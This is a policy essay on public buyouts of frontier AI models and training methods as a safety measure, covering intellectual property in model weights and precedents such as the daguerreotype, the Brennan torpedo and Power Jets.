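# Public Buyouts of Frontier AI Models and Training Methods as a Safety Measure

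## What a government would be buying

In a public buyout, a government pays for the rights to a technology, whether the holder agrees to sell or the state compels the sale. In artificial intelligence, the idea applies to frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A government that feared what such a model could do if it were widely available might buy the rights to it, or to the methods used to produce it, and then withhold the model, release it in stages or attach conditions to its use.

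As of early December 2026, no government had publicly bought a frontier model in order to restrain it. In mid-2026, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* judged that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization", and at the end of October Ackerman (2026) was still calling for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Because there is no purchase to study, this section starts with what a sale would include and which rights the seller could transfer.

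### The parts of a frontier model

A frontier model is stored mostly as numbers. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* describes a model as two files. A short run file sets out the architecture, roughly the order of the model's calculations, and a much larger file holds the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, runs them through the weights in the order the run file sets, and turns the result back into words. Anyone with both files and enough computers can run the model.

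Developers produce the weights in stages. They collect text, code and images, much of it from the public internet, and filter out what they do not want. A program then repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the real one and adjusts billions of weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This process runs for weeks or months on a very large number of specialised chips. Later rounds of training, on worked examples and graded attempts at tasks, teach the model to follow instructions. The training methods are the code, data preparation, experimental results and procedures behind all of this. Engineers also have tacit knowledge, which is know-how that documents do not fully record, such as which settings wrecked a long run and which promising ideas led nowhere.

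According to *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023), most of the technical literature places a model's value in its weights, because producing them takes expensive data, expertise and computing, while architectures are often standard and public. This fits the image classifiers the paper gives as examples better than it fits a frontier model. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, points out that OpenAI used less computing in the first stage of training GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, and got a better model through work in the later stages. On that account, the weights reflect what a laboratory could do when it trained them, and it relies on its training methods to build a better model.

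### Which rights cover which part

Different intellectual property rights protect different parts of an AI system. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, lists copyright for code, patents for eligible systems and methods, and trade secrets for weights and datasets.

The law is most settled for code, but copyright protects only how the code is written, not what it does. A competitor who watches how a program behaves and then writes fresh code will generally not infringe, as WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems* explains, and will hold copyright in the new code. Copyright also requires a human author, so protection weakens to the extent that laboratories have AI write their code. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, warns investors in its *S-1/A*, a share-offering document, that its use of AI models may reduce its ability to protect its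 intellectual property.

It is doubtful that copyright covers the weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, give two reasons to think it probably does not. First, US copyright requires a human to shape the work, and an automated process sets the value of each weight. The US Copyright Office has compared a user who prompts an AI system to someone giving "instructions to a commissioned artist", and Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to developers who choose data and methods and then let training run. Second, weights are functional, closer to a procedure than to a text, and copyright excludes procedures regardless of who wrote them.

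The doubters seem to have the better argument. Developers do steer their models, sometimes closely, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters amounts to authorship. But fine-grained steering affects only a small part of what a model does, and the objection about function would remain even if developers were found to be authors. European law offers no obvious alternative. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026) concludes that a trained model is neither a protected database, nor a copyright work as such, nor, without some further technical effect, a patentable invention.

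A buyer should also worry about other people's copyright. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* argues that if weights amount to a compressed version of the training data, the rights of those who wrote the data extend to the weights. Developers do not own most of that data. They took it from the internet, generally without permission, and SpaceX is already being sued over the works used to train its models. A developer can fairly claim as its own only its selection and cleaning of the data, which it can keep secret, and whatever it has licensed from publishers, which it may be unable to pass on without their consent.

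Patents could in principle cover training methods, and they are the strongest right on the list because they bind even a rival who develops the same method independently. Written Description (2025), a blog on patent law and innovation, gives several good reasons for developers to avoid them: a patent application can become public within 18 months, courts may find the subject matter ineligible, and an owner would struggle to detect infringement inside a competitor's data centre. Keeping a method secret is easier, and the protection has no fixed end.

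So most of the value rests on trade secrets. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its holder keeps it secret. The holder can sue a thief or an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but not a rival who works out the same thing independently. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main federal statute, expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. SpaceX concedes to investors that its precautions may not stop competitors from independently developing similar technology. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* adds that competitors are getting better at reverse-engineering closed systems, and that the European Union's AI Act imposes documentation duties that can undermine secrecy.

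One such technique is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Developers forbid it in their terms of service, but those terms bind only the people who agree to them. Henderson and Lemley observe that a customer can post a model's answers online, where a competitor who never agreed to the terms can train on them. When they wrote, they found no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use.

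The purchase would not include the people who hold the tacit knowledge. A company can own an employee's inventions and enforce a promise of confidentiality, but it cannot own the employee's skill or prevent a resignation. For example, none of SpaceX's key employees has an employment agreement for a specific term.

Computers are ordinary physical property and would be the simplest part to buy if AI companies owned more of them, but the companies often rent. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity until May 2029, though either side can cancel with ninety days' notice. It also describes a separate vehicle, with about $35 billion of debt, that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total computing commitments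 at roughly $800 billion. A state that bought the whole company would take on obligations of that scale, while one that bought only the weights would have to find its own computers to run them.

### Why buying a copy removes nothing

When a government buys a copy of a model's weights, the seller still has the weights, which would not be true of a physical good such as a rifle. Anyone who has copied or stolen the weights still has them too. Economists call such goods non-rival, because one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. A copy is enough for a government that only wants to use the model, but buying one doesn't reduce the number of people who have it, which is a problem if that is the government's aim.

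The seller can promise to delete its copies, and the contract can provide for inspections, but a file that fits on a few disks is hard to account for. A more serious problem is that a rival can build an equivalent model with its own data and engineers, using none of the purchased weights and infringing none of the purchased secrets. If developers had patented their methods, a state that bought the patents could at least forbid competitors in the same country from using them. Because developers chose secrecy instead, the state buys a right it cannot enforce against anyone who develops the same methods independently.

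### Title, possession, exclusion and release authority

The word "ownership" runs together four things that can come apart.

Legal title is a recognised claim to own something. For a frontier model, it means in practice the copyright in the code, any patents, and the standing to sue over stolen secrets. Title to the weights themselves may confer almost no rights if no copyright covers them.

Possessing a copy of a model doesn't require legal title to it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and millions of people possess such models this way. Possession is quite valuable to a state. Grogan argues that a government holding the weights can use the capability on its own terms, because no vendor can later change the conditions or cut off the service. But holding a copy has no effect on the copies other people hold.

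A buyer with a safety purpose would most want the right to exclude others, which depends on having both an enforceable right and defendants whom a court can reach. Meta had difficulty with both after unofficial copies of its Llama model appeared online in 2023. The company sent takedown requests under US copyright law, but Henderson and Lemley report that it gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

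Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is made available. Regulation can give a government this power without any transfer of property. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how a licensing regime could require government approval before a company trains a model, publishes its weights or lets customers query it over the internet. In June 2026 the US government secured restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model without buying anything. The Cairo Review makes the stronger claim that the real battleground is now authority rather than ownership.

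Financial ownership can also come without authority. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned public share offering, describes a special class of stock that gives a company of its founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. A separate trust elects the majority of the board. The shares offered to the public carry one vote each, and those that go mainly to business partners ordinarily carry none. A government could buy every share in both groups, and with them nearly all of the company's economic value, and still lose every general vote in which the founders opposed it.

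These distinctions matter when comparing the forms that an acquisition can take:

- A licence permits the government to use the technology on agreed terms, while the company keeps title and, unless it has promised exclusivity, may go on supplying others.
- An assignment transfers the title itself, after which the company needs permission to use what it sold.
- A purchase of shares makes the government part-owner of the company, an option in which both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have expressed interest, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026).
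- A purchase of the whole company brings over its code, secrets, contracts and debts together, though its employees remain free to leave.
- A compulsory purchase takes property without the holder's consent, in the United States in return for just compensation, the payment that the Constitution requires when government takes private property for public use.

### The case for a buyout

The argument for buyouts begins with a danger that developers acknowledge. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that believes this still has strong reasons to release its models quickly. Mowshowitz interprets the same filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its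 own research.

A payment could change a company's decision about when to release a model. Suppose the company expects a profit of $10 billion if it releases now and $7 billion if it waits a year, because competitors will take some of its customers. Suppose a year of further testing would also spare the public $20 billion of expected harm but deprive users of $5 billion in benefits. Waiting would then prevent $20 billion of harm at a combined loss of $8 billion to the company and its users, but the company would still release now because it receives none of the savings. A payment of more than $3 billion would make waiting the more profitable choice, and the public would be better off than with an immediate release as long as the payment was less than $15 billion.

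A law forbidding the release would delay it for the same year without a payment, so comparing costs and benefits is not enough to justify paying. One further reason to pay is fairness. Investors put $141 billion into Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's count, at a time when the law allowed the company to sell what it built. If the public wants the product held back for its own benefit, there is a decent argument that it should bear the cost. People who expect compensation also have less reason to fight the policy in Congress and in court.

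Cooperation is probably the more valuable part of the purchase. Mark and Scher expect a licensing regime for releases to survive a constitutional challenge, but they think it would need new legislation and might move too slowly for the technology. Secrecy orders over AI research would face a much harder test, because American courts presume that such restraints on speech are unconstitutional. A company that has agreed to sell has little to challenge in court. It can also provide things that a prohibition would not: the locations of the copies, the dangerous behaviours its testers found, and the time of the engineers who understand the system.

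A buyout also removes the seller's profit motive for rushing the model's release, and officials can decide on the release without a quarterly revenue target to meet. This is the most attractive feature of a buyout and also the easiest to overstate. The $20 billion saving in the example depends on no competitor releasing something equally dangerous during the year. The seller also loses its motive only for what it has sold. If it keeps its engineers, training methods and computers, it can use the government's money to train a successor.

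## Deciding whether to release, withhold or direct the technology

A government that buys a technology can give it to everyone, keep it from its rivals, or hold on to it and steer how others develop it. States have bought inventions for each of these purposes. France paid for the daguerreotype, an early photographic process, in 1839 to publish it. Britain bought exclusive rights to the Brennan torpedo in 1887 to keep it from other powers. In 1944 Britain bought Power Jets, the company behind its first jet engine, to organise research for a whole industry.

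The buyer has to settle the purpose of the purchase first, because the same outcome can be a success for one purpose and a failure for another. Translators put Daguerre's instructions into a dozen languages within months, which was what France wanted. The War Office wanted to keep Brennan's drawings secret and would have regarded their spread as a disaster.

### Release: France and the daguerreotype

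Louis Daguerre, a French painter, formed a partnership with Nicéphore Niépce in 1829 to find a way to make permanent images with light and chemicals. Daguerre continued the work after Niépce died in 1833. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, he did not feel comfortable showing samples to attract investors until 1838. According to *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer 1998), an economist's case for purchases of this kind, Daguerre offered detailed instructions to a single buyer for 200,000 francs, or to between 100 and 400 subscribers for 1,000 francs each. He found no buyer.

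Daguerre had trouble attracting investors, probably because he could not stop others from copying his process. According to PCCA's *Louis Jacques Mandé Daguerre*, an introduction to the French bill of 1839, he and his champion François Arago thought a patent would be difficult or impossible to defend because the basic tools and materials were commonly available. The first few customers could have given away the secret an investor had paid for.

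Arago, a noted astronomer and member of the French legislature, argued that the state should pay Daguerre directly and then "nobly give to the whole world this discovery". The government granted Daguerre a pension of 6,000 francs a year and his partner, Niépce's son Isidore, 4,000, with half of each amount to go to their widows. The title page of an 1839 English edition of Daguerre's *History and Practice of Photogenic Drawing* gives the same total of 10,000 francs. At that rate, France would have needed twenty years to pay the sum Daguerre had wanted at once. Kremer dates the purchase to July 1839, but the law, reproduced in Bridgeman Images' *Photography act (on Daguerre's invention), 1839 (photo)*, is dated 7 August. The public announcement followed on 19 August.

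France seems to have paid Daguerre to disclose what he knew, so Kremer's description of the deal as a patent purchase is probably wrong, or at least too simple. Daguerre and Arago doubted that a patent would hold, and the title page of the manual calls the pension a recompense for "giving the secret" to the world. This makes the case more relevant to artificial intelligence, where developers also rely much more on secrecy than on patents.

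France's gift of the daguerreotype to the world did not extend to England. Family Tree's *Daguerrotype is a gift 'free to the world'* (2016) reports that Daguerre's agent applied for a British patent just before the French announcement, so photographers in Britain had to pay for a licence. Kremer writes that the French government allowed the English patent to stay in force. On either account, Daguerre could still charge for the invention in Britain after the French state had paid for it. A buyout gives the buyer only the rights that the contract covers, in the countries it names.

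Elsewhere the process spread very quickly, and other inventors soon improved the chemistry and the lenses. Kremer finds it plausible that free availability led to wider use, which encouraged the improvements, but he concedes that there is no evidence of what would have happened without the purchase. The materials were easy to get, so people might have taken up photography about as quickly anyway.

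The closest comparison is the calotype, a rival process that William Fox Talbot developed independently in England. He patented it in 1841 and charged high fees for it. Photographers abandoned the calotype and the daguerreotype became the standard, and Kremer thinks the fees may be part of the reason. But about twenty years later, photography moved to a new process that, like Talbot's, made prints from negatives. Kremer takes this as a caution that when a state makes one technology free, it draws users away from substitutes still under patent, which may have been better technologies to develop.

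A seller who agrees to disclosure also risks the buyer not paying in full. Kremer's other early example is the cotton gin. Local carpenters and blacksmiths could copy it easily, and its inventor, Eli Whitney, made little from the patent. In 1802 he sold the South Carolina rights to the state for $50,000. The next year the state suspended its remaining payments, sued to recover what it had paid and had Whitney arrested, though the legislature reversed course in 1804. Once the public has an invention, the buyer has less reason to keep paying. An AI company that published a model's weights in return for annual instalments would face the same risk, because it could not take the weights back if the payments stopped.

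### Withholding: Britain and the Brennan torpedo

Louis Brennan, an Irish-born engineer who grew up in Melbourne, invented a torpedo that carried two drums of wire, each connected to a propeller. A steam-driven winch on the shore pulled in the wires, which turned the drums and propellers and drove the torpedo forward. The operator could steer it by pulling one wire faster than the other. Turner (2014), in *Louis Brennan (1852-1932)*, calls it the world's first practical guided missile.

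The Admiralty decided that Brennan's torpedo was unsuitable for ships, but the War Office wanted it to defend harbours. In 1883 the War Office agreed to support Brennan while he perfected the design, in exchange for the right to buy it before anyone else. The agreement did not fix a price, which was a mistake, as ministers came close to admitting in the House of Commons (Hansard, *HC Deb 10 March 1887 vol 311 cc1755-868*). Brennan had given two months' notice in October 1886 that the torpedo was ready. By then the government had spent about £20,000 on it, its own experts had recommended it, and Brennan believed he could get a higher price elsewhere.

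Brennan had asked for £100,000 in 1882, when the weapon was still imperfect, and settled for £110,000. The War Office would pay £30,000 first, then £16,000 a year for five years, provided the secret did not leak through any fault of his. Turner puts the total at about 20 million Australian dollars in modern money.

Many MPs thought this far too much. Henry Labouchere, who moved to strike out the first instalment, asked who would guarantee against someone inventing a much better torpedo the following year. Samuel Storey said that an engineer in his constituency, Sunderland, had already built one on the same principle. George Shaw Lefevre pointed out that the government had never bought an exclusive right of this kind, and predicted that inventors from all over would ask for the same terms.

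People outside the government also had difficulty checking the price. The minister responsible, Henry Northcote, relied on a committee made up mostly of military and naval officers. When Edward Reed asked why it included no distinguished mechanical engineer, another member answered, "He would tell the secret." Shaw Lefevre wanted a parliamentary committee to look into the purchase. Bernard Molloy replied that such a committee could not judge the weapon without learning how it worked, and that a member might then let the secret slip in conversation. Molloy supported the purchase, but his argument points to a problem for any buyer who needs secrecy, because the more valuable the secrecy is, the fewer people can check whether the technology is worth the money.

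Several members suggested paying a royalty on each torpedo instead of a large fixed sum. William Henry Smith, then First Lord of the Treasury, refused because under a royalty agreement the government could not have stopped Brennan from offering the weapon to other countries. Smith was mostly paying to keep it from them. He thought that even five years of exclusive possession would be a very great advantage.

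Sceptics doubted that the secret would last five years. Alfred Illingworth did not believe the government could guarantee it for three months, since it would have to share it with the workmen who built the torpedoes. When he spoke, Chatham Dockyard had just dismissed a draughtsman for selling information, as The Spectator's *12 March 1887, page 3* reports. A supporter of the purchase had told the House that foreign governments would pay twice the price, but Charles Bradlaugh reasoned that nobody would bid £220,000 for something they knew nothing about. The supporter answered that the torpedo's power was well known and only the mechanism was secret. Labouchere's motion lost by 192 votes to 77.

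The War Office then took considerable trouble over secrecy. According to Turner, officers, soldiers and civilian workmen at the shore stations all signed declarations of secrecy, and civilians could enter only the area where they worked. The factory sealed the depth and steering mechanisms, and the officer in charge of each station checked the seals and recorded them in a register. The War Office refused to supply even the colony of Victoria, which had given £700 towards the original development, until it knew what precautions would be needed to protect the secret.

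Some of what they were guarding was already public. Brennan had held a British patent, which is a published document, since September 1877. In the summer of 1887, less than four months after the vote, the journal *Engineering* printed a two-part description of the torpedo. When this led to questions in Parliament, the Secretary of State for War answered that he had been assured the articles contained nothing that could not have come from "information open to the public", according to a catalogue summary of *The Brennan torpedo*, a follow-up item in the same journal. The summary also includes the reasonable question of what the secret was in that case.

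The War Office lost control of the Brennan torpedo's principle early on, if it ever had it, but probably kept the engineering details of the sealed mechanisms secret for more than a century. Turner says that exactly how the steering gear worked the rudders is still unknown, and according to *The Brennan Torpedo*, a history of the weapon and its stations, no detailed drawings exist to help restore the one surviving example.

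The evidence does not show that buying the Brennan torpedo denied anyone a weapon they would otherwise have had. Neither Turner nor *The Brennan Torpedo* mentions a foreign copy, but that may be because the secret held or because nobody wanted one. A 1932 obituary of Brennan, reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Louis Philip Brennan*, says foreign governments were considering several other controllable torpedoes at the time, which gave them less need for his. In an 1890 report preserved as Papers Past's *The Brennan Torpedo*, the MP Robert Hanbury claimed that foreign governments had condemned the principle altogether, but he was hardly neutral, since he considered the weapon an ingenious toy.

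The torpedo became obsolete for reasons unconnected with secrecy. In 1905 an official committee recommended removing it from the ports because its range was only about 2,000 yards and crews had difficulty launching it at night. Turner adds that a new breech-loading gun did the job far better, and that the last stations had closed by 1911. Ironically, Northcote had defended the purchase partly by arguing that a station with twelve torpedoes would be cheaper than a large gun, at £6,000 against £15,000. The army never fired a Brennan torpedo in combat. Labouchere correctly predicted that something would supersede it, but this took longer than he expected. Britain had nearly two decades of exclusive use, several times what Smith had said would justify the money.

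According to Hansard's *HC Deb 13 July 1897 vol 51 cc24-5*, the government had spent £265,320 in connection with the torpedo by 1897, more than twice the purchase price. Some of the money went on keeping the inventor, Brennan. In 1894 the War Secretary reported that Brennan and his colleagues had received £22,850 in salaries since 1887 (Hansard's *HC Deb 03 May 1804 vol 24 cc232-3*, whose title misprints the year). He said the department could make the torpedoes without them, but would then lose the inventive ability that had already greatly improved the weapon.

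### Direction: Britain and Power Jets

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, designed a jet engine in the 1930s but could not persuade the Air Ministry to fund it. He and his partners set up Power Jets in January 1936 with a little private money. *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a chronology of the company, traces how it came to depend on the state. The engine first ran in April 1937. By mid-1938 the company was down to £1,200 and had trouble raising more from investors, partly because the Official Secrets Act now covered the project. Ministry contracts kept it going, and in May 1941 an aircraft with a Whittle engine made Britain's first jet flight.

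The ministry placed production orders with manufacturers other than Power Jets, and in October 1941 it had an engine flown to the United States and handed to General Electric, whose own version was powering an American aircraft a year later. Whittle resented the arrangement. In April 1943 he proposed to Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, that the state nationalise the entire gas turbine industry. He argued that Power Jets' shareholders were the only private investors who had risked their money, while companies working on government contracts were receiving the patents and know-how. Cripps decided to nationalise only Power Jets.

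The government had most of the bargaining power in setting the price. In December 1943 Cripps told the directors that the Treasury would not pay more than £100,000. They asked for arbitration, the ministry refused, and in January 1944 they reluctantly accepted £135,000. Grace's Guide gives the final figure as £135,563 10s. These figures come from later histories of the company. Cripps did not name a sum when small shareholders complained through their MPs that the terms were unfair. He replied that the directors had agreed to the terms, that the shareholders would have a vote, and that the government merely wished to take back premises and machinery it had provided (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 April 1944 vol 399 cc756-7*, 1944).

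That last point had some merit, since the public had paid for much of what Power Jets used. But the state was also the company's main customer, had supplied its factory and had kept it from seeking money freely, so the agreed price is weak evidence of what the engine was worth. Whittle's own reward suggests that the price was low. He took nothing from the sale, having earlier offered to surrender his shares, but in 1948 a royal commission on awards to inventors raised his award to £100,000, nearly three-quarters of what the government had paid for the whole company.

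Cripps explained the purpose in a written answer, Hansard's *HC Deb 20 April 1944 vol 399 c386W* (1944). The state would turn Power Jets into a centre for gas turbine research and share the results with the private firms building engines. He promised that the arrangement would assist and stimulate private enterprise, not restrict it. The purchase was therefore meant to speed up the technology, and the government wanted ownership so it could decide who did which part of the work.

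After the war the government merged Power Jets into a new National Gas Turbine Establishment, which would do research and leave the manufacture of engines to industry. The engineers disliked this division of work. Whittle resigned in January 1946. Hansard's *HC Deb 15 April 1946 vol 421 cc2357-9* (1946) shows that 16 specialist engineers had also resigned by April, and one MP suggested that they did not care to be "bossed about by non-technical civil servants". Papers Past's *More Resignations* reports that another eight engineers and draughtsmen followed. Shepherd's newspaper report from the same month, *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry*, gives the more substantial reason that the team had become convinced it would never get to make turbines to its own designs.

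Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the government was trying to buy. If it wanted Whittle's team, it lost most of what it had paid £135,000 for within two years. The loss was smaller if the aim was for British industry to make good engines, because according to Grace's Guide private manufacturers quickly hired the people who left. Shepherd saw a personal tragedy for those involved but no threat to the country's progress in jet engines. A government that nationalised an AI laboratory for safety would have more reason for concern, because engineers who left for competitors would take their tacit knowledge to the companies whose pace the government may be worried about.

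British jet technology also reached the Soviet Union after the war. According to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Frank Whittle*, the Labour government gave away a Rolls-Royce engine in 1945. The more usual account is that Rolls-Royce sold the Soviet Union its Nene engines with the government's approval, and Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15 fighter.

The state's ownership of Power Jets, the pioneering company, seems to have made little difference to that sale. Rolls-Royce was a private company, the Nene was its product, and Cripps had promised in 1944 not to restrict firms in its position. Ministers could have blocked the export by refusing permission, whether or not the state had bought Power Jets. This is an inference from who owned what, and the government's papers on the sale might complicate it, for example if the patents that came with Power Jets gave the state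 an additional say over the Nene, though a British patent would not have stopped a Soviet factory from copying an engine it already had.

### Choosing a purpose for a frontier model

Most economists who favour buyouts want the state to release what it buys, as France did. Kremer proposes that governments set the price of patents by auction and place most of those they buy in the public domain. He argues that a patent holder charges far more than it costs to supply one more customer, so people go without something they could have had cheaply. One of his examples is AZT, an HIV drug that was too expensive for pregnant women in poor countries who could have used it to avoid infecting their children.

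The same reasoning would apply to a harmless AI model. Suppose a company charges $100 a year for access that costs it $10 to provide. A million people pay. Another million would pay $50 but not $100, so they do without. If the state buys the rights and lets anyone offer the service, competition pushes the price towards $10, and the second million people each gain $40 worth of value that nobody was getting before. That is a gain of $40 million a year. (The first million save money too, but their saving is the old owner's loss, for which the state has paid.)

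Now suppose that the wider access also adds $60 million a year in expected harm, because some of the new users commit fraud or attack computer systems. The release then makes the public $20 million worse off. The high price that Kremer would like to remove had incidentally been preventing some of this harm. His case for release rests on evidence that inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners. A government considering a safety purchase suspects that a particular model is worth less to society than to its owner, so it should generally want to withhold the model.

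The Brennan torpedo is the obvious but imperfect precedent for that remedy. Britain bought the weapon to keep it from other countries, then installed it at eight sites of its own. It was not worried about its own use of the torpedo. A government that buys an AI model because the model is dangerous also has to restrain itself, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies, which may be the most eager to use it. None of these three buyers set out to restrain itself. American policy on atomic patents is a closer precedent because it grew out of fear of the technology itself.

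One danger a buyout might address is misuse after release. Publishing a model's weights cannot reduce the number of people able to misuse it, and it cannot practically be reversed, as Meta found when it tried to remove copies of Llama from the internet. The best argument for publication is that defenders also get the model and outside researchers can find its flaws. This could be persuasive for a model of modest ability, or for one whose equivalent anyone can already download. It is a poor argument for a model that could help a novice cause a catastrophe, because a single attacker may do harm that many defenders cannot undo.

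Withholding gives the strongest protection against misuse of the particular model the state has bought, but only until somebody steals the weights or builds an equivalent. Brennan's case suggests that the buyer should worry more about equivalents than about theft. The War Office sealed its mechanisms and counted the seals, while foreign governments looked at other designs. Direction offers less protection, because some people can use the model, but it preserves more of the benefits. The state could, for instance, give hospitals and software maintainers access before the general public, or offer the model only through a monitored service.

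Hurried testing is a different problem, and direction seems the best answer to it. Withholding a model removes the commercial pressure to release it just as well, but can make the testing itself worse. If only a few cleared officials may examine a model, fewer people can notice its faults, much like Molloy's problem with the parliamentary committee. A directing state can bring in outside testers under agreed conditions, but it needs engineers who understand the model. Power Jets shows how easily a government can lose such engineers by giving them work they don't want.

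A government that owns the technology may also rush, because ministers have deadlines and rivals of their own. Brennan's two months' notice led the government to put a very large commitment into a supplementary budget, and several MPs complained that they were being rushed. A state that believed a foreign power was about to deploy a similar model might test the one it had bought less carefully than the company would have.

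Of the three options, release does the least to address hurried testing, because most of the testing then happens after publication, when users discover the faults. That was tolerable for a photographic process, which users also improved.

A race between firms is the hardest of these dangers to reduce through a buyout. Release would help in one way. Kremer argues that patents encourage companies to spend heavily on imitating each other's inventions, and that making an invention free removes the reward for imitation. If the state published the leading company's training methods, its competitors would have no reason to work them out again. However, they would begin the next round from a more advanced position and with money to spare, which would probably speed up the race to develop what no company has yet achieved.

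If a government pays one company to withhold its model, every other company can keep developing its own, and the prospect of payment may attract more developers. The government could turn down torpedoes from the inventors Shaw Lefevre described as "coming from all quarters". But a government that had paid one AI developer to withhold a dangerous model would find it awkward to refuse the next developer with an equally dangerous one.

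Government direction could slow a race only if it covered most of the competing companies. Whittle saw the problem with buying only one company, which Cripps preferred not to address. Whittle's motive was fairness to his shareholders, but the same reasoning applies to pace, because a state that buys one company can direct only that company while the rest follow their own plans. Nationalising every leading laboratory would address this within a single country, at enormous expense, but would not reach foreign competitors. According to the Cambridge account of Whittle's career, Germany flew a jet aircraft in 1939, nearly two years before Britain did. Neither the Official Secrets Act nor a purchase by the British government could have delayed that flight.

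A public buyout is most likely to work against misuse or rushed testing of a specific model, and is unlikely to work against a race to develop AI. A government that mainly fears the race should probably start with rules that bind every company and use buyouts as a supplement.

A government can change its purpose over time. It can withhold a model while testing it, then direct a limited release, then publish the weights once comparable models are common or defences have improved. Once it has published the weights, it can no longer withhold the model or direct its use. This is a strong reason for a buyer who is unsure about the danger to begin by withholding, even if it expects to release the technology eventually, as France did.

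A government that withheld the technology would need to decide in advance whether to stop withholding it on a fixed date, after particular test results, or when a competitor released something equivalent. Without such a condition, officials could hold on to a useful and fairly safe model only because nobody wanted to be responsible for releasing it. Users would lose its benefits, and the public would keep paying for secrecy that no longer protected anyone.

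## Choosing which assets to buy

Once a government has settled on a purpose, it could buy one model's weights, a right to block the model's release, the training methods, the services of the staff, the computers, or the whole company. It can judge each option by what the seller could still do immediately after the sale and how soon the seller could rebuild what it had sold.

Private companies have bought most of these kinds of assets, so their deals give some evidence of what buyers think they need. But a private buyer wants to use the technology and often doesn't mind if the seller keeps using it, while a government buying for safety cares mainly about what the seller and its rivals do next.

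### One model's weights

A laboratory that sells the weights of its newest model and deletes every copy it has kept can no longer run that model. It still has its older models, the data and code that produced the new one, and the engineers who did the work. If it also has the computers, it could repeat the training in the weeks or months the first run took, perhaps faster, since it now knows which settings work. The retrained model would not be an exact copy, but it would probably have much the same abilities, including the dangerous ones.

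A laboratory that sold a model might prefer to start on a better one. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory writing as jhallard, calls a single model "a depreciating asset". In the essay's invented scenario, a government forces a company to hand over a model. Within a quarter the model is no longer among the best, and within a year it may be behind what hobbyists can run on their own machines. These timings are only an insider's guess, but if they are about right, a government that bought only the weights would be paying to withhold something that others could soon match.

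Existing advice to governments on acquiring AI is of limited help here. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes options ranging from paying a provider for each query, through licensing a model and adapting it on government computers, to training one from scratch. Cost and control both rise across this range. But the paper is concerned with a government's control over its own use of AI, which is greatest when the government trains its own model from scratch.

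### A right to block release

A government could leave the weights where they are and pay for a veto over the model's public release. This should cost less than buying the weights, and the seller would have nothing to rebuild. But the seller could still use the model for everything else, including developing a successor. Hallard considers this internal use the most important source of a laboratory's lead, because most of the daily work is software development, which a better coding model speeds up. Hallard also considers it the hardest source for outsiders to see.

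The contract would also have to define what it covers. If it named one model, the company could train that model for another week and release the result under a new name. A better contract would cover any model that scored above a stated threshold on agreed tests of dangerous abilities, or that took more than a stated amount of computing to train. The seller would find that definition harder to get around.

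### The training methods

Buying the training methods goes further than buying a model alone, because the methods also produce its successors. But a laboratory that handed over its files would still employ engineers whose tacit knowledge would probably let them rewrite the essential parts within months.

Even with all the files, a government team might struggle to use the methods it had bought, while the seller's engineers could be the people best able to recreate them. Hallard says that laboratories have no fixed recipe, that luck and hurried judgement decide a depressing amount, and that one laboratory's improvements may not fit another's architecture. To keep the seller from recreating the methods, the government would need it to promise not to use them at all. For a company whose business is developing models, that is close to a promise to shut down, and it would presumably charge accordingly.

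### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft has been buying rights to frontier AI for years. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the terms in May 2026 when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as reported by Piedmont Exedra (2026). In deals in 2019, 2021 and 2023, Microsoft invested $13 billion and provided custom-built supercomputers. In return, it received a share of the profits, an "exclusive" licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology (though OpenAI could sell its own), and know-how. The know-how was to come through people as well as documents, so Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future one for every ten people OpenAI employs.

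The two companies revised the agreement in October 2025. The terms that OpenAI (2025) published treat models and the methods behind them differently:

- Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032.
- Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, run through 2030 or until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first.
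- Weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models generally do not count as research, so Microsoft keeps its rights to them.

The exception is models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. These do count as research, so Microsoft's rights to them may end earlier. That is reasonable for a company that wants products to sell, but a government worried about safety would want the longer rights to cover research and internal models instead, because a laboratory's most capable model is often one it has not released.

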